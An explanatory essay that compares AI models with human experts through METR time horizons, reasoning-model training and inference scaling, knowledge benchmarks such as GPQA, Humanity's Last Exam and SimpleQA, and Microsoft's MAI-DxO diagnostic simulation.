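The best-known measure that relates AI to human working time is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean, as people often assume, that a model can work for 12 hours or that it finishes 12 hours of work in some shorter time.

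For most tasks, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as quickly as they can, and times them. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

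An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and β equal to 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore three hours.

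The table shows how the 50% horizon grew between early 2025 and early 2026. The data for the first four models come from METR (2026), and the data for the last come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in hours | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
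| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

The intervals widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then made a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on the tasks in this set with checkable answers. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year.

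Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That differs a little from 3.6, but it uses only the two end points, and the tasks changed in between.

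The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, because people differ so much in how long they take. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

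Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR's professionals come to each task without knowing the project and so take longer than someone who works on it every day. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and people disagree about how far the horizons apply to messier work.

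Equal multiples of human time don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for the early part of the trend than for the models of 2026, whose horizons are all well past 30 minutes.

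A time horizon measures difficulty, not speed, because the calculation uses only the time humans take. The agent has a limit on tokens and time, but any success within that limit counts the same, whether it took ten minutes or ten hours. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people or model instances could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals another bug that makes sense only if you know the earlier ones.

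METR says that agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". Agents have less to look up than people do, and they often write code in one go where a person would revise it. METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend heavily on the company running the model and on the agent's setup.

Restricting the comparison to successful tasks overstates the agents' speed advantage. Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person on tasks at its 50% horizon. If checking takes no time and failures are independent, it needs two attempts on average, so it is only 2.5 times as fast overall. If each check takes a fifth as long as doing the task by hand, it is only 1.25 times as fast. On shorter tasks the agent fails less often and keeps more of its advantage. A longer horizon therefore increases speed indirectly, by raising the success rate on all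 tasks shorter than the horizon.

### People working with AI

Most people who use AI at work still do part of the work themselves, so another way to measure speed is to time people with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

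The result dates from when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. The people studied had also worked on the same software for years, so they had little to gain from a tool with no prior exposure to it. But Wang and colleagues observed something similar in their recordings of freelancers. Workers who used AI for individual steps within their routine were 24.3% more efficient, while those who handed over whole tasks were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results.

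METR started a larger trial later in 2025, but by February 2026 it had concluded the design no longer worked. Many programmers didn't want to do tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but the trial couldn't reliably show by how much.

A pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant AI. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a language model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The study compares two generations of AI on a single task and doesn't show how long the work would take without AI. The 4.4 hours also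 exclude any time participants spent away while the agent ran.

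## Spending time on reasoning to get better answers

A model that writes 4,500 words a minute can answer almost immediately, or it can take longer and reason first to improve its accuracy. The improvement ranges from almost nothing to a lot, depending on the task.

### How developers train reasoning models

A model trained only to predict text can already write out some reasoning steps, because its training text includes worked solutions. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, makes it far better at this. Developers collect checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming exercises with tests. The model writes several attempts at each task, often eight or 16. A program then gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward (Yue, Chen and colleagues,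 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts the average reward for a problem from the reward for each attempt. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a score of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The program then makes the tokens in the correct attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

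The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Habits such as checking a result or going back after a mistake become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often. Its reasoning usually gets longer for the same reason.

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a description of its training. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Over the same training run, the reasoning R1-Zero wrote out grew from hundreds of tokens per problem to thousands.

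### Why written steps help

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it has to write something.

Suppose a model has to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some huge fixed number, and repeat this with each result until it has done 1,000 squarings. There is no known general shortcut, so each squaring has to wait for the previous remainder. A model with 60 layers that answers immediately would have to fit all 1,000 squarings into those 60 layers. If it writes down each remainder, the remainder becomes part of its input, and the model can start the next squaring from there. Over 10,000 tokens of working, the model runs through its 60 layers 10,000 times, for a total of 600,000 layers of computation in sequence.

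*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how the number of written reasoning steps affects which problems transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, so that a million-token problem gets about 20 steps, the steps add little power. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve sequential problems that it probably couldn't solve otherwise. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found the same benefit in experiments with networks that had few layers.

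Early models reached this limit quickly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites results for Codex, an OpenAI programming model from 2021, whose success rate on chains of simple text operations fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation. At a factor of 2.5, five more operations would cut the success rate about a hundredfold.

That limit has since risen, but models still do far better with written working. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, when it had to answer immediately, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a typical AIME contestant about 3.5 minutes. With written reasoning and tools, the model's equivalent time horizon on METR's software tasks was 5.3 hours, about 90 times as long. This comparison is rough, because the subjects differ and Greenblatt had a model estimate the human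 times. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the ability to reason without writing appears to be growing exponentially, but that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. Reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer working.

### How accuracy rises with thinking time

When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of the model's AIME accuracy against the computation used to answer. According to Epoch AI, 100 times as much computation raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. The points lay roughly on a straight line because the horizontal axis was logarithmic, with the same width for every tenfold increase. Such a curve is called log-linear, and its equation is

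score = a + b × log₁₀(C),

where C is the amount of computation, a is the score when C is 1 and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. For o1, b was about 30. Each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that charts with a logarithmic cost axis make progress look better than it is, because the cost grows exponentially as the score rises in equal steps. Running a model repeatedly and keeping any correct answer produces similar lines, so a straight line doesn't show that the model is reasoning well. It also reproduces a 2024 METR chart in which human experts gained much more from extra time on AI research tasks than any model did.

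At 100 tokens a second, a model produces 360,000 tokens of reasoning in an hour. If it scores 50% after a minute of thought and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in time, it would score about 68% after an hour, which is 60 times as long. Gaining another 18 points would take another 60-fold increase, to 60 hours.

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) points out that the total work of relating tokens to earlier ones grows with the square of the chain's length. An hour's chain therefore requires 3,600 times as many of these comparisons as a minute's. To reduce this work, developers often have the model replace its earlier working with a summary, which is shorter but may leave out something the model needs later.

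*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports these curves for more recent models. The institute gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than most published tests allow. Each run was one continuous attempt in which the model could submit any number of answers. In half the runs, it was told whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain over a typical token budget, with the last column calculated from the others.

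| Test | Subject | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge and reasoning | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks using text commands | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
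| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench came from a small increase in the budget, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. A 625-fold increase in the budget had almost no effect on HealthBench scores. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because they count a model's best submission even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most tests, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

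Newer models gained more from the largest budgets, mainly because they could solve harder problems and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early, while those of later models generally kept improving.

McFadyen and colleagues found no clear fall in the tokens needed for each FrontierMath problem a model could solve, but Epoch AI reports a large fall in the total tokens needed to reach a given score. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort used 5 million that December. The results are compatible because a stronger model can reach 27% by solving the easier problems with few tokens, then use more tokens on problems the older model never solved.

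Models from late 2026 show a similar trade-off between time and quality. In the table of writing speeds above, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 57 at maximum effort, where it takes 27 times as long to deliver a short answer. Its score rises by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in time.

Thinking time can also make up for less training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that on a test of reasoning over long texts, models trained with roughly a tenth of the computation needed about ten times as many tokens to get the same score. But past a certain point, more tokens no longer made up for less training.

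### When extra thinking fails

Some tasks depend more on knowledge or care than on long chains of reasoning. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Raising GPT-5.6 Terra to high effort used 12% more tokens and lowered its average score by 1.0 point, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scores on individual tasks changed no more than they did between two runs at the same setting. Aggarwal and colleagues found that on short desktop tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash took twice as long at medium effort as at low effort and got the same score. On longer tasks, however, medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%.

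Too much thinking can lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models with 32 billion weights between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 AIME problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so accuracy in newer models probably peaks at a higher number of tokens, if it peaks at all.

Giving a model too little time to reason can lower its score and also raise the total cost. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the standard setup, the model scored 17.5% at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. Low effort probably cost more because a model that plans poorly makes more moves, and each move requires more reading and writing. More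 reasoning doesn't always raise the score, however, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, twice its score at low effort.

In the standard setup, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down between moves. In a second setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, including none. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that keeping earlier reasoning and summarising long histories roughly tripled the score with a sixth of the output tokens. Some of the extra reasoning that models seem to need is therefore repetition of reasoning that wasn't kept.

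### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning could improve a model in two ways, by making the same amount of thinking more effective or by making longer thinking worthwhile. Ord's October 2025 essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, estimates the size of each effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the first was trained from the second. On hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 points higher. Six of those points remained when both models wrote the same number of tokens, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer thinking accounted for 63% of the gain on a graduate-level science test and 92% on a mock AIME mathematics exam.

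Researchers also disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

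1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared base models, which had not yet had reinforcement learning, with versions trained by it. Most of the mathematics tests used models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The researchers read the working for the 25 hardest problems that a base model had solved in one set and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses did not explain the result. The base models also already had a reasonable chance of writing the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, makes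 good solutions more frequent without going beyond what the base model can do. Training on a stronger model's working, known as distillation, did add new abilities.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a model can gain new abilities even while its pass@256 falls. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. The training still narrows the range of approaches the model tries, so the model can stop solving other problems. When they trained a 7-billion-weight model for 20 passes through the problems instead of five, its single-attempt accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

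During training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems that it had solved became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. They scored wrong answers −1 and right answers +1, so the model could learn to avoid a failed approach even when every attempt had failed.

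*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. If a small sample of attempts includes no correct one, training can commit the model to a wrong approach before a correct attempt appears. This suggests that better training could prevent much of the loss.

Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 0.003% of the time, and 256 attempts have less than a 1% chance of including a success. If training raises each step to 99%, the chain succeeds 37% of the time, so the model can often solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

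Yue and colleagues' result therefore looks right for small models with short training runs, but too strong as a general limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, takes the similar position that training mainly sharpens what a base model already does well but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. Epoch AI goes further and says that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of thinking. OpenAI (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model disproved a geometry conjecture that had stood for nearly 80 years, but without a test of the base model this can't show what training added. For comparisons with people, the single-attempt score usually matters more, because somebody who needs one proof gains little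 from a model that writes a correct one every 10,000 attempts, unless a program can pick it out.

### How much of the speed advantage is left

If an expert takes T seconds over a problem, and a model writing S tokens a second needs N tokens to match the expert's answer, the model is faster by a factor of

T × S ÷ N.

If a task takes an expert an hour and a model writes 100 tokens a second, the model is 360,000 ÷ N times as fast as the expert, where N is the number of tokens it needs. A model that needs 36,000 tokens is ten times as fast, and one that needs 360,000 is no faster.

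Models usually keep a good part of their speed advantage on problems they can solve. GPT-5.2 used 5 million tokens on Epoch AI's main FrontierMath set of about 290 problems and solved 27% of them, which comes to about 64,000 tokens for each correct answer, including the tokens it spent on failures. Writing that many tokens takes about 11 minutes at 100 tokens a second, whereas a typical problem in the set takes a specialist several hours. The model was therefore more than ten times as fast, though the problems it solved were probably the easier ones.

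Models also tend to think longer about problems that take people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that the length of a model's working tracks human reaction times in simple psychological tasks. Changing the effort setting didn't alter the match, which suggests that the setting mainly limits how long a model may think rather than determining how long it does.

A model's speed advantage disappears quickly when it has to think longer to match an expert. Suppose it finishes in a thirtieth of the expert's time but scores 10 points lower, and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in thinking. Matching the expert takes ten times as many tokens, so the model is then only three times as fast. If it starts 15 points behind, it needs 32 times as many tokens and is slightly slower than the expert.

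Faster chips let a model do more reasoning in the same time. Hardware that generates 750 tokens a second instead of 100 would let this model gain about nine points without taking any longer. On a task like HealthBench, where the curve is almost flat, the same hardware would deliver the answer sooner but hardly improve it.

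## How much they know compared with one expert

Longer reasoning doesn't help a model that never learned the fact it needs. Comparing a model's knowledge with a person's means comparing four things: how many fields each covers, how deeply each knows them, how accurately each recalls facts, and how well each connects facts from different fields. A family doctor covers more fields than a heart surgeon but knows less about heart surgery, and either may forget a dose or miss a link between two symptoms.

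The result also depends on which humans the model is compared with. A specialist is strong in one field, and a generalist is competent in many. A panel of specialists is the hardest to beat because it can give each question to the member who knows that field.

### Depth in three sciences

David Rein and colleagues at New York University built GPQA in 2023 to test depth of knowledge in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for a doctorate wrote four-option multiple-choice questions in their own subject. A second specialist tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. Three people with similar training in a different subject then tried it, with full use of the web but not AI assistants.

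Specialists answered about 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% if mistakes they later recognised are left out. The outsiders got about 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, despite spending an average of more than half an hour on each question.

On a test divided equally between the three sciences, a physicist with a web browser would therefore get about 65% on the physics questions and 34% on the rest, or 44% overall. A panel with one specialist from each science would get 65%.

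Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists could answer and most outsiders could not. OpenAI paid experts with doctorates to take it and reported in September 2024 that they scored 69.7%, against 78% for its o1 model. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. One model thus outscores a panel of specialists on self-contained questions in these subjects, although a chemist who had spent years on a question's exact topic would do better than the average chemist did.

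Scores on GPQA are now too high for the test to show how much more the models of late 2026 know. Gemini 3 Pro missed about 16 of the 198 questions, and chance alone can move a score by nearly four points in either direction. If ten of the official answers are wrong, an error rate of about 5%, most of those misses could come from faulty questions rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Breadth across a hundred fields

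The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI set out to make a harder and much broader test, described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They collected questions from academics around the world, tried each one on the leading models of the time, and rejected those the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate training commented on the remaining questions, and the organisers and subject experts made the final choice. The exam has 2,500 questions, some with images, and every answer is short enough for a program to mark. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

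Most models first scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, partly because the organisers had removed questions that models could answer. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different reasoning test, reports a top score of about 38% on the exam's public leaderboard early that year. Stronger models have come out since, so 38% is better read as a lower limit for late 2026 than as an estimate. The AI Security Institute found that a larger token budget also raises scores on this exam.

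The human score is much less certain. *ReThinker* (2026) gives human experts an average above 90% but cites no measurement, and the figure could only apply to experts answering questions in their own specialities. According to the same paper, the exam's 2,158 text-only questions cover more than 100 disciplines, and 45% of the questions are in mathematics. A mathematician who got 90% of the mathematics questions right and none of the others would score about 41%. A real mathematician would score lower, because the questions come from many branches of mathematics and few people work in more than one or two. The leading models of early 2026 were therefore well ahead of any individual on breadth, though a panel with the right specialist for every question might still have beaten them.

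Faulty questions make that last comparison hard to settle. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the official answers. The exam's organisers found that experts disputed about 15% of answers across the public set. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a panel that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, and a model that scores 38% is right on about 45% of the questions with correct official answers.

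The screening probably made this problem worse. Suppose 5 out of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 60% of the other 95. The screening removes 57 sound questions and leaves 38. It removes almost none of the faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to about 12%, or 5 of the remaining 43. Any test that keeps only the questions models get wrong will increase its share of faulty questions in this way.

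Phan and colleagues also measured the models' calibration by comparing their stated confidence with their actual accuracy. A model that reports 80% confidence on a group of questions and gets 10% right is off by 70 points, and the models they tested had average errors above 70 points. A specialist asked about hummingbird tendons would usually admit to not knowing.

### Recall of obscure facts

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests recall more directly, with about 4,000 short questions that each have one undisputed answer, such as a date or a name. The questions need hardly any reasoning, and the models answer without searching the web. OpenAI chose the questions to be difficult for its own models, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's factual claims are false.

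These results come from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, its report on the two models' safety tests. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score if a wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | −2 |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | +3 |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | −59 |

o3 knew slightly more than the older o1, but it practically never declined to answer. On an ordinary exam that is sensible, because a guess costs nothing and might be right. A doctor or lawyer who guessed whenever memory failed would be dangerous, and if each wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, o1 comes out ahead. Scores have since improved. Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 on SimpleQA Verified, a shorter version with corrected questions, which still leaves more than a quarter of the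 answers wrong or missing.

o4-mini did poorly because smaller models have less room for knowledge about the world, as OpenAI explains in the same document. Two studies have estimated how much a model can hold. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. They found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (another name for a weight). In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings, which can only be memorised because they have no patterns to learn. They found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This higher figure is for raw memorisation, so 2 bits is the better guide to usable facts.

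At 2 bits each, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's model could hold about 400 gigabytes, or 40 times the space that Trazzi and Yampolskiy allowed for an offline copy of Wikipedia. The model would hold somewhat less than that, because models that use only some of their weights for each token store a little less per weight. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime, roughly 1/3,000 as much. He worked from experiments on how fast people learn and forget words and pictures, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is much too large to be explained by that.

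A model with so much capacity still gets obscure facts wrong because storing a fact also depends on how often it appears in training. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times. When each appeared 100 times, the model stored about half as much. A famous physicist's birthplace appears on thousands of web pages, while a minor physicist's may appear on three. The model can still produce a plausible town for both, because it has learned what a birthplace looks like in a sentence.

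Looking things up solves much of this. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90% on SimpleQA, against 38% for the model alone. Search also helps with information published after a model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. If a model's cut-off is in January, its training data won't include a drug warning issued that March, and it may confidently recommend the drug unless it searches first.

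Search can't find knowledge that nobody has written down. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of laboratories that try to repeat a published experiment and fail until someone from the original team flies in and shows them where to kick the machine. Tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam can't include this kind of knowledge, because their questions need written answers that reviewers can check. Their scores therefore reflect what models have learned from books but leave out what experts know that isn't written down, and nobody has a good measure of how much that unwritten knowledge is worth.

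### Connecting facts in a diagnosis

Diagnosis is a better test of whether someone can use knowledge from several fields together, because a patient's symptoms aren't sorted by medical speciality. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation. They and others at Microsoft published the final version of the paper in *Science* in October 2026.

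The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model marks the final diagnosis out of five. A mark of four or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's care would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

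Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions, and the second picks tests that would distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly. Generalist physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

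The two scores for physicians help to separate recall from the other parts of expertise. Access to references added 14 points, while the system led unaided physicians by 61, so most of its lead must come from something other than access to facts. References help only when a doctor already suspects the right kind of disease.

In one case, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), a patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO took into account that the patient had had stomach bypass surgery and ate little fruit, raised the possibility of scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. The medical facts it used are all in ordinary textbooks, but usually in separate ones for surgery, diet, dentistry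 and neurology.

On average, though, the five-doctor arrangement adds less than that case suggests. The table shows figures for several models with and without it, from Dmytro Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

| Model | Cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hard | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hard | 72% | almost 87% |
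| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | about 85% | about 85% |

GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt was already more than twice as accurate as physicians with references. The arrangement helped that model mainly by cutting the estimated cost of each case from about $8,400 to about $5,400.

### What the simulation leaves out

Microsoft compared its system with generalists working alone, but hospitals would normally send cases this hard to specialists or a team. A kidney specialist would probably do better than a generalist on a kidney case but not on the others. A fair comparison for a system that covers all of medicine would be a panel of specialists, which the study didn't include. The emergency cases are closer to what generalists see, so the 33-point lead there is more informative than the larger lead on the hard cases.

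The opening summary also makes the diagnosis easier. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters, in a report KSL published as *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). King was criticising older tests that supply every finding at once, but this simulation also starts with a summary, though a much shorter one. In one case, the summary mentions a man's fever, his breathing failure and a high proportion of red cells in his blood, and whoever wrote it already knew which of his many test results mattered.

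Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and lie about how much they drink, whereas the gatekeeper answers accurately in clinical language. The test also doesn't require feeling an abdomen or noticing that a patient looks worse than an hour ago. Every journal case has a disease interesting enough to publish, so the hard set can't show how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in a patient with a cold. The researchers didn't measure treatment or whether anyone recovered. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey raised a similar objection to an earlier study in *Science*, pointing out in comments published by the Science Media Centre that the AI had written second opinions and had not managed patients.

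The models' training data may also have included text about some of the cases. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside the newest 56 cases, many of which were published after the training cut-offs of the models they were testing in 2025. This check is weaker for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, after the journal had published all 304 cases.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found models accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at an earlier step, the differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could explain what a doctor has seen so far. Doctors use that list to decide which tests to order, so a model that performs well on a complete file could still misdirect a real investigation. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center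 in Boston, in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its assessments with their doctors'.

### Why so much knowledge led to so few discoveries

Recognising scurvy means connecting facts that medicine has already connected. In a question quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised almost everything people have written had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure for one might work for the other.

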